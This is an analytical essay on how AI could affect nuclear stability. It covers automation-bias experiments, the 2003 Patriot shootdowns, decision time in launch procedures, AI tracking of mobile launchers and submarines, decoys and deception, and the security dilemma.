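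On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They did better on the 88 events where the aid was right. On the other 12, the published averages imply that they got fewer than 6 right, while students without the aid got almost all of them right. The higher overall score might justify using the aid in a job where every event matters equally, but in nuclear warning one rare failure could matter more than all the routine successes.

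The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 percent on average when it was 94 percent, yet they still made errors by following it. Telling officers that their software is fallible may therefore not be enough to prevent such errors.

Nuclear forces often rely on a second person to catch mistakes, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. If this carried over to missile warning, training would help officers resist a false alarm but would not help them notice an attack the software had missed.

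These volunteers were students in the 1990s who faced no consequences for missing a gauge. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

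People who were least familiar with AI changed their answer after its advice about 19 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent of the time for those with middling familiarity and 22 percent for the most familiar. These figures are the basis for the earlier point about people who know a little about AI. Some of the advice was right, however, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Participants were also more willing to follow an adviser that was still in testing if it was an AI than if it was a person, which is worrying for a military in a hurry to install new software.

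### Soldiers and undertrust

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Using a statistical model, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also paid more attention than the public to testing, and changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing as when its testing was unfinished.

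This fits the expectation that military training limits automation bias, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in the practice rounds compared with 52 percent for the public, although the analysis adjusts for this. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues found that undertrust was far more common than overtrust. Cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of the trials analysed. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, in 3.9 percent of trials compared with 9.0 percent.

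The undertrust figures may be too high, however. The article says the analysis covered only cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials, 1,592, looks too large for that. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI contradicted the participant. If the analysis included cases where the AI agreed with a correct first answer, people who sensibly kept that answer would count as rejecting good advice. The authors also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in their own judgment, not because they distrust the AI.

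None of these experiments measured how much more readily people act on an alarm when false alarms become 100 times rarer, which the earlier calculation requires. The closest evidence is a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This supports the idea that people believe a system more as it becomes more reliable, but doesn't show how much more. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that experts often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them, based on its authors' tests of people working with AI.

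### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot is designed to hit missiles and aircraft within seconds, so its crews had very little time to question the computer's output. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the systems that tracked targets and distinguished friend from foe. Established practice in the units also favoured the automated settings.

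Horowitz presents the case as one of automation bias, in which operators trust a machine too much, while SIPRI's 2020 study attributes it to operators losing track of events. The first problem calls for training in when to doubt the machine, and the second for better displays, more time or fewer tasks. Both may have been present, in which case training alone would not have been enough.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships, and argues that the Army's way of working favoured the system while the Navy's favoured the human. But the *Vincennes*, the earlier example of too little trust in automation, was an Aegis ship, and by the paper's account its crew overrode a correct identification of the Iranian plane as civilian. A policy of trusting people more can therefore also lead to deaths.

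These cases are useful because, unlike the experiments, they involved real crews and weapons. But investigators study crashes more closely than occasions when crews trusted a machine the right amount, so the two cases don't show how often either error happens.

### Independent sensors, human checks and training

The best reply to these worries, made at SIPRI's workshops, is that careful states don't act on a warning from a single system. States could also train officers to expect errors and have them check each warning.

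Two mediocre sensors can be more informative than one very good one, but as the earlier example of two warning systems showed, the gain depends on their faults being independent. If two systems like the original one have independent faults, and an alarm counts only when both raise it in the same hour, a joint alarm on an ordinary day is about 91 percent likely to be real, compared with 0.1 percent for an alarm from one system alone.

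If 1 percent of each system's false alarms come from a cause that affects both systems, joint false alarms become about 100 times as common, and the chance that an alarm from both systems is real drops to 9 percent. Officers who still assumed the systems were independent would think an attack about ten times as likely as it is.

Machine learning makes such shared causes more likely in some respects. Two companies might train different programs on the same simulated attacks, so both programs would have the same gaps. A third program might merge the satellite and radar data before any officers see them, leaving them no separate readings to compare. Older causes remain. A faulty chip can corrupt messages to several command posts, as one did in 1980, and a harmless rocket will show up on every sensor that works properly. An opponent could also attack both systems, in which case the calculation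 for random faults would not apply.

If an enemy blinds one sensor during a war, a rule that requires warnings from two sensors will suppress a true warning. A government that fears this may accept a warning from a single sensor during a crisis. It would then lose the second sensor's protection against false alarms when it was most inclined to believe them.

A human check can also lose its independence. An officer who sees the software's verdict first may look for evidence that supports it. It would be safer for the officer to record a judgment from the raw data first, much as participants did in the aircraft experiments. But this takes time that officers may not have, and it requires people who can still read the raw data. Horowitz warns that a government that trusts its algorithms completely may employ fewer watch officers or none.

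Training should include cases where the software is wrong, since officers will rarely see them in ordinary service. But if drills vastly outnumber real alarms, officers may assume that a real one is another drill. Realistic drills also require realistic simulated attack data, which could reach the live display, as happened at NORAD in 1979.

A government could also use the software only to check alarms from older equipment, never to raise its own. The software's errors could not create a false alarm, but they could lead the government to dismiss a real attack, and an opponent would know to try to cause that error. A state that could still retaliate after a first strike might accept that risk, but one that depended on launching before the warheads landed probably would not.

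## Whether faster machines give leaders more time or less

People who expect AI to lower the risk of nuclear war often argue that it will give leaders more time to decide, while their critics expect it to leave leaders less. Horowitz sets out both arguments.

The two arguments often concern different periods. AI is supposed to save leaders time between a missile's launch and its arrival, which is half an hour at most. Much of the time they might lose would be lost earlier, in the hours or days of a conventional war that moves too fast for anyone to follow. A government could therefore lose days before a launch and still gain minutes after it.

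### From launch to launch order

A government that wants to fire its silo missiles before an attack destroys them has to complete several stages within the flight time of the incoming warheads. The table uses Lowther and McGiffin's figure of about 30 minutes for the flight of a land-based missile. The stages follow American procedure, but the minutes for each are illustrative.

| Stage | What takes the time | What AI could shorten | Minutes |
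|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A satellite has to see the rocket's heat | Seconds of processing | 1 |
| Assessment | Officers compare satellite and radar data | The comparison, but not the wait for radar | 9 |
| Conference | Duty officers reach senior officers and the president | Connecting people, preparing the briefing | 4 |
| Decision | The president listens, asks and chooses | Finding information | 12 |
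| Transmission and launch | Crews confirm the order and fire | Finding a working link | 4 |

The curve of the earth limits the assessment stage. It hides a missile from a ground radar until the missile has climbed high enough or come close enough, and no software can make the radar detect it sooner. Even at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, the missile is visible only to radars within about 3,400 kilometres.

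Procedure limits how much time AI could save in the later stages. AI could do little to speed up the sending of American launch orders, which is already automated. SIPRI notes that in the United States, Russia and France the leader can order a nuclear strike alone, while China may require a decision by a collective body. Gathering several people takes time, and AI could save that time only by leaving some of them out. China and India also typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to fire regardless of their software.

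Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, missiles arrive much sooner, and the fixed stages could take up the whole flight time. A few saved minutes would be a larger share of that time, but leaders might still have no time to make a real decision.

### What a saved minute is worth

If AI cut the assessment in the table from nine minutes to six, the president would join the conference three minutes earlier and have 15 minutes to decide instead of 12. Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" and ease the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment, which people fall back on under pressure, and slower, deliberate reasoning.

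The value of extra time depends largely on what the president learns in it. Suppose the satellite alarm has a 50 percent chance of being real, and the radar would detect 95 percent of real attacks. If the radar then shows nothing, the chance that the attack is real drops to about 5 percent (0.025/0.525). A president willing to fire at a 40 percent chance would fire before the radar report but not after it. Waiting a minute for the radar is therefore far more useful than studying the same satellite data for another minute.

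The software saves three minutes by letting officers call the conference before the radar data arrives. Calling it early is safe if everyone then waits for that data, but more false alarms will reach the president, including some that the radar would have shown to be false first.

Extra time can also make a dangerous option practical: launching before an incoming missile hits. A submarine-launched missile arrives in about 15 minutes. If detecting it, assessing the warning, conferring and transmitting the order take 14 of them, the president has one minute to decide, and no sensible planner would rely on launching before impact. If software saves three minutes, the president has four, and planners might think it could work. A government that used to depend on forces able to survive an attack could gradually come to rely on launching on warning because its software had improved.

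### How the time disappears

The Federation of American Scientists reports that participants in its 2025 workshop worried about "unintended decision time compression", in which AI analyses might encourage leaders to decide sooner and so speed up a conflict. Suppose an assessment arrives three minutes earlier, but the president's advisers also expect an answer three minutes earlier. The president then has no extra time to decide, and the order goes out with less evidence behind it. Staff could also use up the three minutes by adding options to the briefing, though this would be less dangerous.

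A rival's AI can also reduce the time a president has to decide, although it can't make the rival's existing missiles fly faster. Suppose that after launching a nuclear attack, the rival uses AI to find the transmitters that carry launch orders and destroy them with conventional weapons five minutes sooner than it otherwise could. The president must then decide five minutes earlier.

| Who has the faster software | President's time to decide |
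|---|---|
| Neither side | 12 minutes |
| Only the president's side, for warning | 15 minutes |
| Only the rival, for strikes on transmitters | 7 minutes |
| Both sides | 10 minutes |

With both programs in use, the president has ten minutes, two fewer than before either existed. The strike software causes the loss by removing five minutes. A test of the warning software alone would correctly show a gain of three minutes, and without it the president would have only seven. If both countries used AI for warning but not against each other's command links, both could have 15 minutes. But neither could easily check that the other was complying, and armed forces want faster strike planning for conventional war anyway.

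### *When Speed Kills*

Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, he examined how greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices might affect arms races, deterrence and escalation during a war.

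Armed forces have an incentive to observe, decide and act faster than their opponents, because doing so can leave an opponent reacting to events that are already over. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. A government that expects a war to last months can see how it goes before considering nuclear weapons, but one that fears losing within days, or losing its leaders in the opening hours, may want to decide in advance whether to use them.

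Horowitz, citing *When Speed Kills* in his 2026 article, says such a government may turn to launch on warning or to pre-delegation (authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons). Both would keep its deterrent working if events moved too fast for its leaders to respond. They would also make accidental or unauthorized war more likely for as long as they stayed in place, even if the fast war never came.

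Horowitz thinks fear alone could produce this effect. He says that other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, might also seem to speed up war, but that AI combines speed with overconfidence and the temptation to leave judgment to an algorithm. AI Frontiers also lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation among the ways AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a faster war would lead to a riskier nuclear posture. A government that feared a rapid defeat could instead put more missiles on submarines or build better-protected command posts. But these take years and a lot of money, while a leader can pre-delegate launch authority by signing an order.

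### Wargames about speed

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND's Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation in a conventional conflict. Players commanded crewed and uncrewed systems and could choose how much autonomy the machines had, changing it during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

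Giving a machine more freedom to fire can be a credible threat because it leaves the player less able to hold back. This becomes a problem when the player wants to calm things down. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An adversary that turns its ship away may be offering a way out, but a system set to high autonomy could respond before any person had considered the offer.

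The study also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies and opponents may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. These findings are in some tension, which is unsurprising in a self-described exploratory study. It recommended more games, including some at the strategic level.

One game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Without a slower version for comparison, nobody can tell whether the same players would have escalated anyway. The game also concerned conventional war, so its escalation is at most a step toward nuclear use. It did meet the standard Wong gave in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview about another game. She said a good game raises questions about what has just happened and leads players to insights they hadn't thought of.

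Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games that simulate combat to study deterrence or escalation control, because military and political questions need very different information. This warning applies less to Wong's game, which was about deterrence from the start, than to attempts to draw nuclear lessons from a game about fighting at sea.

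The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled study in early 2023. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much or how Purple used it.

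Following a script, Purple started a crisis, struck Orange's bases with cruise missiles, and then attacked Green's early-warning radars and satellites while threatening nuclear use. Players chose responses from a menu and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6. The two groups' risk ratings did not differ significantly in either round after Purple's strikes. But in the last round, players who didn't know Purple's AI capabilities chose significantly stronger conventional responses.

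The study is too small for CSIS to treat its results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With 14 or 15 players in each group, a standard test reliably detects only a very large difference, roughly one standard deviation. The exercise also varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how fast either side could act, so it provides little direct evidence about whether AI leaves leaders less time to decide.

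The players' discussions are more relevant to speed. Both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis and talk to Purple's leaders. Players who knew Purple's AI capabilities considered attacking the systems that supported its decisions, to give people a chance to respond before Purple could retaliate at machine speed. Attacking an adversary's computers to gain time could easily backfire, because it may leave the adversary with less time, or at least less information. CSIS warns that blinding an adversary might trigger an automated retaliation system like Perimeter, and some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms producing advice based on old data.

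### The value of delay

A panelist at the 2026 roundtable challenged the assumption that a faster response is better, saying that slow diplomacy can calm a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this view with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy.

The Cuban missile crisis supports the panelist's view. President Kennedy and his advisers debated in private for almost a week before he announced a naval blockade, and several of them favoured bombing at first. With only an hour, he might well have chosen an air strike. But the delay also had a military disadvantage, because Soviet crews in Cuba used that week to make their missiles ready.

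As the earlier comparison of two such states showed, delay is less dangerous for a state with submarines at sea than for one that relies on silo missiles. A more survivable force can therefore partly substitute for a faster warning system, and it gives leaders hours to decide rather than the minutes gained from faster software.

The 2025 workshop's report similarly objects that key assumptions behind putting AI into nuclear command, including those about decision time, have not been tested against alternatives that might bring similar benefits with less risk. It found no agreed American guidance or metrics for making that comparison. In the timeline above, a president who rehearsed the emergency conference twice a year might save two of its four minutes without any new software. Giving up launch on warning, the alternative discussed earlier, would save far more time.

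### What to measure

AI gives leaders more time to decide if, when both sides use it, it lengthens the interval between a leader's first usable briefing and the last moment an order would still be effective. Engineers can easily measure how much faster a program processes a warning, but that measurement alone would not show whether the interval is longer.

Researchers could estimate AI's effect on decision time in timed exercises with serving officers. They would need versions in which neither side had AI, only one side had it, with each side taking a turn, and both had it. They would also need to record when the leader decided, what he or she checked first, and whether a false alarm led to a launch order. If AI on both sides gave leaders more time and they used it to catch more false alarms, the optimists would have good evidence. If leaders had more time but simply gave orders sooner, the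 critics would be right even though the software worked. Another version without AI, but with better rehearsals or a different launch policy, would provide the comparison the Federation of American Scientists found missing.

This would take many exercises. If the time available typically varied by four minutes between runs, researchers would need about 63 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-minute difference between them. Conventional air-defence units could provide larger samples sooner, because their computers can log when a target appears and when an officer gives an order. If a new program detected aircraft 40 seconds earlier and officers also fired 40 seconds earlier, they would have had no extra time to check what they were shooting at.

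## Whether AI can expose hidden missiles and submarines

A government can safely wait out an alarm only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. States protect their weapons by hardening them in silos and bunkers, by hiding them, and by owning more than an enemy could destroy. AI mostly affects hiding. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which move around and shelter under netting and bridges and in tunnels. Missile submarines can stay underwater for months.

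AI could search data from satellites, drones and undersea microphones faster than people can. It could also match faint signals from different sensors and send a drone for a closer look, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up.

### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensing

The best-known argument that nuclear forces are getting harder to hide is *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Lieber and Press. They argue that better weapons and sensors are weakening states' ability to protect their arsenals, and they list AI among several technologies that add to the effect.

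The argument about weapons concerns accuracy. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary its authors wrote of their own article, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. At the 2017 rate, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 of 200 silos intact, and two per silo would leave about 2 if failures are independent.

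Attackers used to have trouble aiming several warheads at one silo, because the first explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead. Lieber and Press think accuracy has removed this problem, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. An accurate warhead either destroys the silo or fails on the way, in which case no explosion disturbs the next one. Attackers can also use smaller warheads and explode them high enough to avoid fallout. That would kill far fewer civilians, which could make a first strike more tempting in a crisis.

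In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, which can monitor an area for longer and send data to commanders faster.

Ludvik accepts the trend but finds the evidence about hidden forces weaker than the evidence about silos. Lieber and Press estimated how much of North Korea's road network sensors could watch, and acknowledged in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as China and Russia, which is about 140 times the size of North Korea. Their submarine data come from the Cold War, because current data are secret.

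Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. In 1960, Ellsberg gave nearly the opposite advice, to protect American forces without making them much better at striking first. Lieber and Press accept that counterforce may provoke arms races, but they expect the United States to build the same sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway.

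### Hitting a moving launcher

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher travelling at 50 km/h and then loses sight of it. After 10 minutes, the launcher could be up to 8.3 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 220 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, that area grows ninefold, to about 1,960 square kilometres.

Suppose also that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, so it covers about 28 square kilometres.

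| | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Area to cover | 220 sq km | 1,960 sq km |
| Warheads, by simple division | 8 | 70 |
| Warheads, if the circles overlap to leave no gaps | About 12 | At least 84 |
| Warheads, if the launcher must stay on one straight road | 3 | 9 |

Roads help the attacker a great deal by limiting where a mobile launcher can go, although every junction adds another stretch to cover. Rivers and soft ground also confine a launcher, while hills and tunnels can shield it from a blast.

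By simple division, destroying 50 launchers would take 400 warheads after 10 minutes and 3,500 after 30. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

A RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe gives somewhat lower figures of three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads per launcher for a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if launched from close by. Even conventional weapons might work if their flight took only a few minutes, and a threat to use them is much more credible than a threat to start a nuclear war.

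AI can shorten the time it takes to find a launcher in satellite images, but not the attacking missile's flight time. Suppose analysts take 20 minutes to find the launcher, and the missile then flies for ten. Software that finds it in one minute cuts the total delay from 30 minutes to 11, and the number of warheads needed from 70 to 10. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the attacker must still cover 1,960 square kilometres even with instant analysis, unless the missile can receive a new position in flight and steer towards it. Horowitz adds that sending the location to the forces that will strike also takes time.

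The software must also distinguish launchers from ordinary lorries. If a country has 50 launchers and 100,000 lorries, a program that wrongly flags 1 percent of the lorries will report about 1,000 of them alongside the launchers. Following each suspect vehicle for a few days would rule out most of the lorries, because they would be seen making deliveries. But that requires sensors that can track the same vehicle through cloud and at night.

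Launchers are easiest to attack before they leave their bases. A state in a crisis therefore has good reason to disperse them early, even though a rival may mistake this for preparation to fire, as A did in the hypothetical crisis above.

### Finding every launcher at once

An attacker who destroys most of a rival's missiles still faces retaliation from the rest. The next table shows what happens to 50 launchers if the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one and the results are independent.

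| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 8 percent | 2.5 |
| 99 percent | 61 percent | 0.5 |
| 99.9 percent | 95 percent | 0.05 |

The chance of destroying each launcher is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of destroying it once found. If a system locates a launcher 99 percent of the time and weapons destroy 96 percent of the launchers it locates, the combined chance is about 95 percent, which only reaches the first row of the table.

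However, the strikes may not succeed or fail independently. Suppose the tracking software has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes every strike miss, and otherwise works perfectly. The chance of destroying each launcher is still 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 8 to 95 percent. There is also a 5 percent chance that the attacker starts a nuclear war without destroying any launchers. Peacetime tests might not reveal such a flaw, especially if the defender had planted it.

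Destroying every mobile launcher would not disarm a state that has other nuclear forces. Against Russia, for example, an attacker would also have to destroy the silos, bombers and submarines at the same time.

### Submarines

In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment wrote an article for Foreign Affairs on whether AI could end mutual assured destruction. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that November, Winter-Levy gave three reasons why submarines are so hard to find. The ocean is enormous. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies depend mainly on sound, which the sea distorts and shipping increasingly drowns out. And engineers design every part of a modern submarine to be quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

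AI could help find submarines by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar used to look for faint wakes on the surface. Horowitz describes an American project, Task Force Ocean, that sought to build large sets of ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can. Underwater drones could carry more sensors to more places. AI might also help a state hack the systems a rival uses to communicate with its submarines.

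The number of acoustic sensors needed to watch an area of ocean depends heavily on their range. A sensor that detects a submarine 10 kilometres away covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching 10 million square kilometres would take about 32,000 of them. With a range of 1 kilometre, it would take about 3.2 million. AI that doubled the range would cut the number by three quarters, but a submarine quiet enough to halve the range would cancel that gain.

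Choke points make submarines far easier to find. Fifty sensors, each with a range of 10 kilometres, could watch a line 1,000 kilometres long. Soviet submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and they were noisier than American ones. At times during the Cold War, according to International Security, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. American submarines sail straight into open ocean from either coast, so a rival can't easily trail them.

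A submarine detected at a choke point and travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres a day later. A drone could follow the submarine, but over a ten-week patrol at that speed the drone would have to travel 16,800 kilometres without losing contact, and most underwater drones have little endurance. They also have trouble reporting what they find, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a loud acoustic signal would reveal the drone. Horowitz thinks that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known choke points, would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

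States can also interfere with the search. They can jam sensors, sabotage those in contested waters, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China usually keep their missile submarines near home, where their own sensors and drones can help protect them.

Winter-Levy expects detection to remain a matter of probabilities, and says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would be disastrous for the attacker. He cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years. This argument is weaker for Britain, which has no other nuclear forces and may have only one missile submarine at sea. An attacker would need to find only that submarine and the others in port.

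### Deception

At RAND's second workshop in 2017, one group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could allow a state to track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program makes fakes and another tries to spot them, so the fakes become more convincing. The second group thought most machine learning is inherently open to such manipulation, and that states could exploit this weakness to keep a rival from tracking their launchers.

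A state can mislead a rival's software without having access to it. If launchers always shelter in forests during exercises, software trained on those exercises will learn to look for them in forests. In a crisis, the state can send the launchers to industrial estates instead.

Decoys also force the attacker to choose between missing real launchers and using warheads on decoys. Suppose a country adds 450 decoys to its 50 launchers. An attacker who can't tell them apart needs ten times as many warheads. Software that correctly rejects 90 percent of the decoys leaves only 45, but if it also rejects 5 percent of the real launchers, an average of 2.5 will escape. The attacker can set the software to reject fewer vehicles, but then has to hit more decoys. AI can make cheap decoys useless by comparing shape, heat and radio signals, so the defender may need expensive ones.

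Participants in RAND's third workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communications that supply the AI with data. This might work well in a war, but blinding a rival's satellites during a crisis could look like the start of an attack.

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study, later developed the case for deception in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI may increase uncertainty in war as well as reduce it, because states can use it to confuse an enemy's sensors and the software that interprets them. If he is right, hidden forces could remain hidden even as sensors improve. But a state that relies on deception can't see what its rival has detected, so it may never know whether its decoys are working and could fear a first strike even if its forces are secure.

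### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No government has published a test showing that AI can continuously track a nuclear-armed rival's launchers or submarines. Most of the public evidence from these two years comes from expert assessments and attacks on easier targets.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 is the most relevant event. Ukraine smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the airfields, which supports RAND's point that cheap conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces from close range. But the bombers were parked in the open at known bases, so the attack is little evidence of whether AI could find a launcher in a forest.

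SIPRI's paper of the same month considered large arsenals fairly secure for now and smaller ones less so. It noted that even after an attacker finds dispersed or hardened targets, destroying them still takes many weapons. Horowitz (2026) considers it unclear whether AI will undermine retaliatory forces on land or at sea, and thinks the many ways a strike could fail would make an attacker hesitate. Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could put deterrence at risk. Winter-Levy also accepts that a state might gain a temporary advantage before its rival could respond.

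These assessments suggest that large, varied arsenals are safe for now. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s because they depend on how quickly sensors, drones and countermeasures improve relative to one another.

### Believing in a capability

Geist and Lohn point out that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it doesn't work, as long as one side believes it does. Both its owner and the rival can be wrong about what it can do.

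| Does the system work? | Who believes it works | Likely danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both sides | The owner is tempted to strike, and the rival to fire first |
| No | Only the owner | The owner attacks and suffers retaliation |
| No | Only the rival | The rival raises its alert level or fires first |
| No | Neither side | Little, unless opinions change in a crisis |

Slightly overestimating the chance of destroying each launcher can greatly inflate the estimated chance of destroying them all. A president who believes a strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would put the chance of destroying all 50 at 61 percent. If the true figure for each launcher is 95 percent, the chance of destroying all 50 is only 8 percent. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. That skepticism would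 provide some protection against overconfidence, but Chinese leaders could not count on it.

Russia's missile programme may show that fear of a rival finding mobile missile launchers can change a country's nuclear forces, whether or not the rival can find them. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely more on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo missiles. Geist and Lohn think fear of American threats to the mobile force helped persuade Russia to invest in silos again, with a missile called Sarmat. A silo would probably not survive an attack unaided, so this puts more pressure on Russian leaders to launch before the warheads arrive.

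Geist and Lohn's claim that near success in tracking may be more dangerous than success is plausible but unproven. Neither side has much reason to act on tracking that is plainly useless, and if tracking is plainly complete, the weaker side may give way because it has no missiles it can count on using. In between, the weaker side still has missiles to fire but fears losing them, which makes it more willing to strike first. The stronger side may see all the launchers for only a few minutes and feel that it must attack now or lose the chance. But complete tracking has its own danger, since it would remove the fear of retaliation that keeps the stronger side from choosing war.

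History gives some reason to doubt that leaders would attack even if they had a real advantage. Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers, but that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of such an attack has ended in one. He attributes this above all to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography. A state can still benefit from the capability without attacking, because a rival that fears it may make concessions.

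Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a set distance from mobile launchers. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 150 kilometres in 10 minutes and 450 in 30. Keeping such missiles 450 kilometres away would give the launchers 30 minutes to move, however quickly an AI found them. Inspectors could check for missile batteries more easily than for software, but ships, aircraft and smuggled drones would be much harder to keep that far away.

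## Whether fear of a rival's AI drives arms racing

A government that thinks a rival's tracking software has made its own missiles easier to find can build more of them. The rival may then feel less safe and build more as well, even if the software never worked.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma, a term from John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts a vicious circle even if every group wants only safety.

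In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis gives the example of a British officer's 1903 memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain an advantage if only it built one, and would be worse off if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money to end up where it started. The officer favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

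Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. In an arms race, defence has the advantage if a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack with less than a dollar of its own. Each response is then smaller than the last, and the race settles down. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

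Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". A missile useful only for retaliating against cities counts as defensive, because firing it first would be suicidal. Missile defences and submarine-hunting forces count as offensive, because they could let a country attack and escape retaliation.

The next table applies the two variables to some invented examples of AI.

| | Rivals can tell what it is for | Rivals can't tell |
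|---|---|---|
| Defence is cheaper | Software that finds working radio links to submarines: little reason to respond | Tracking software that cheap decoys can fool: small build-ups that level off |
| Offence is cheaper | A visible fleet of submarine-hunting drones: the rival arms, but against a real threat | Tracking software that decoys can't fool, run on ordinary intelligence networks: both sides arm quickly |

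Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects this approach, arguing that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always leads them to compete. If he is right, it would matter much less whether rivals could recognise an AI system as defensive. The deep arms cuts that Washington and Moscow made after the Cold War are hard to explain on his view, but they don't clearly support Jervis either, since political relations had also improved.

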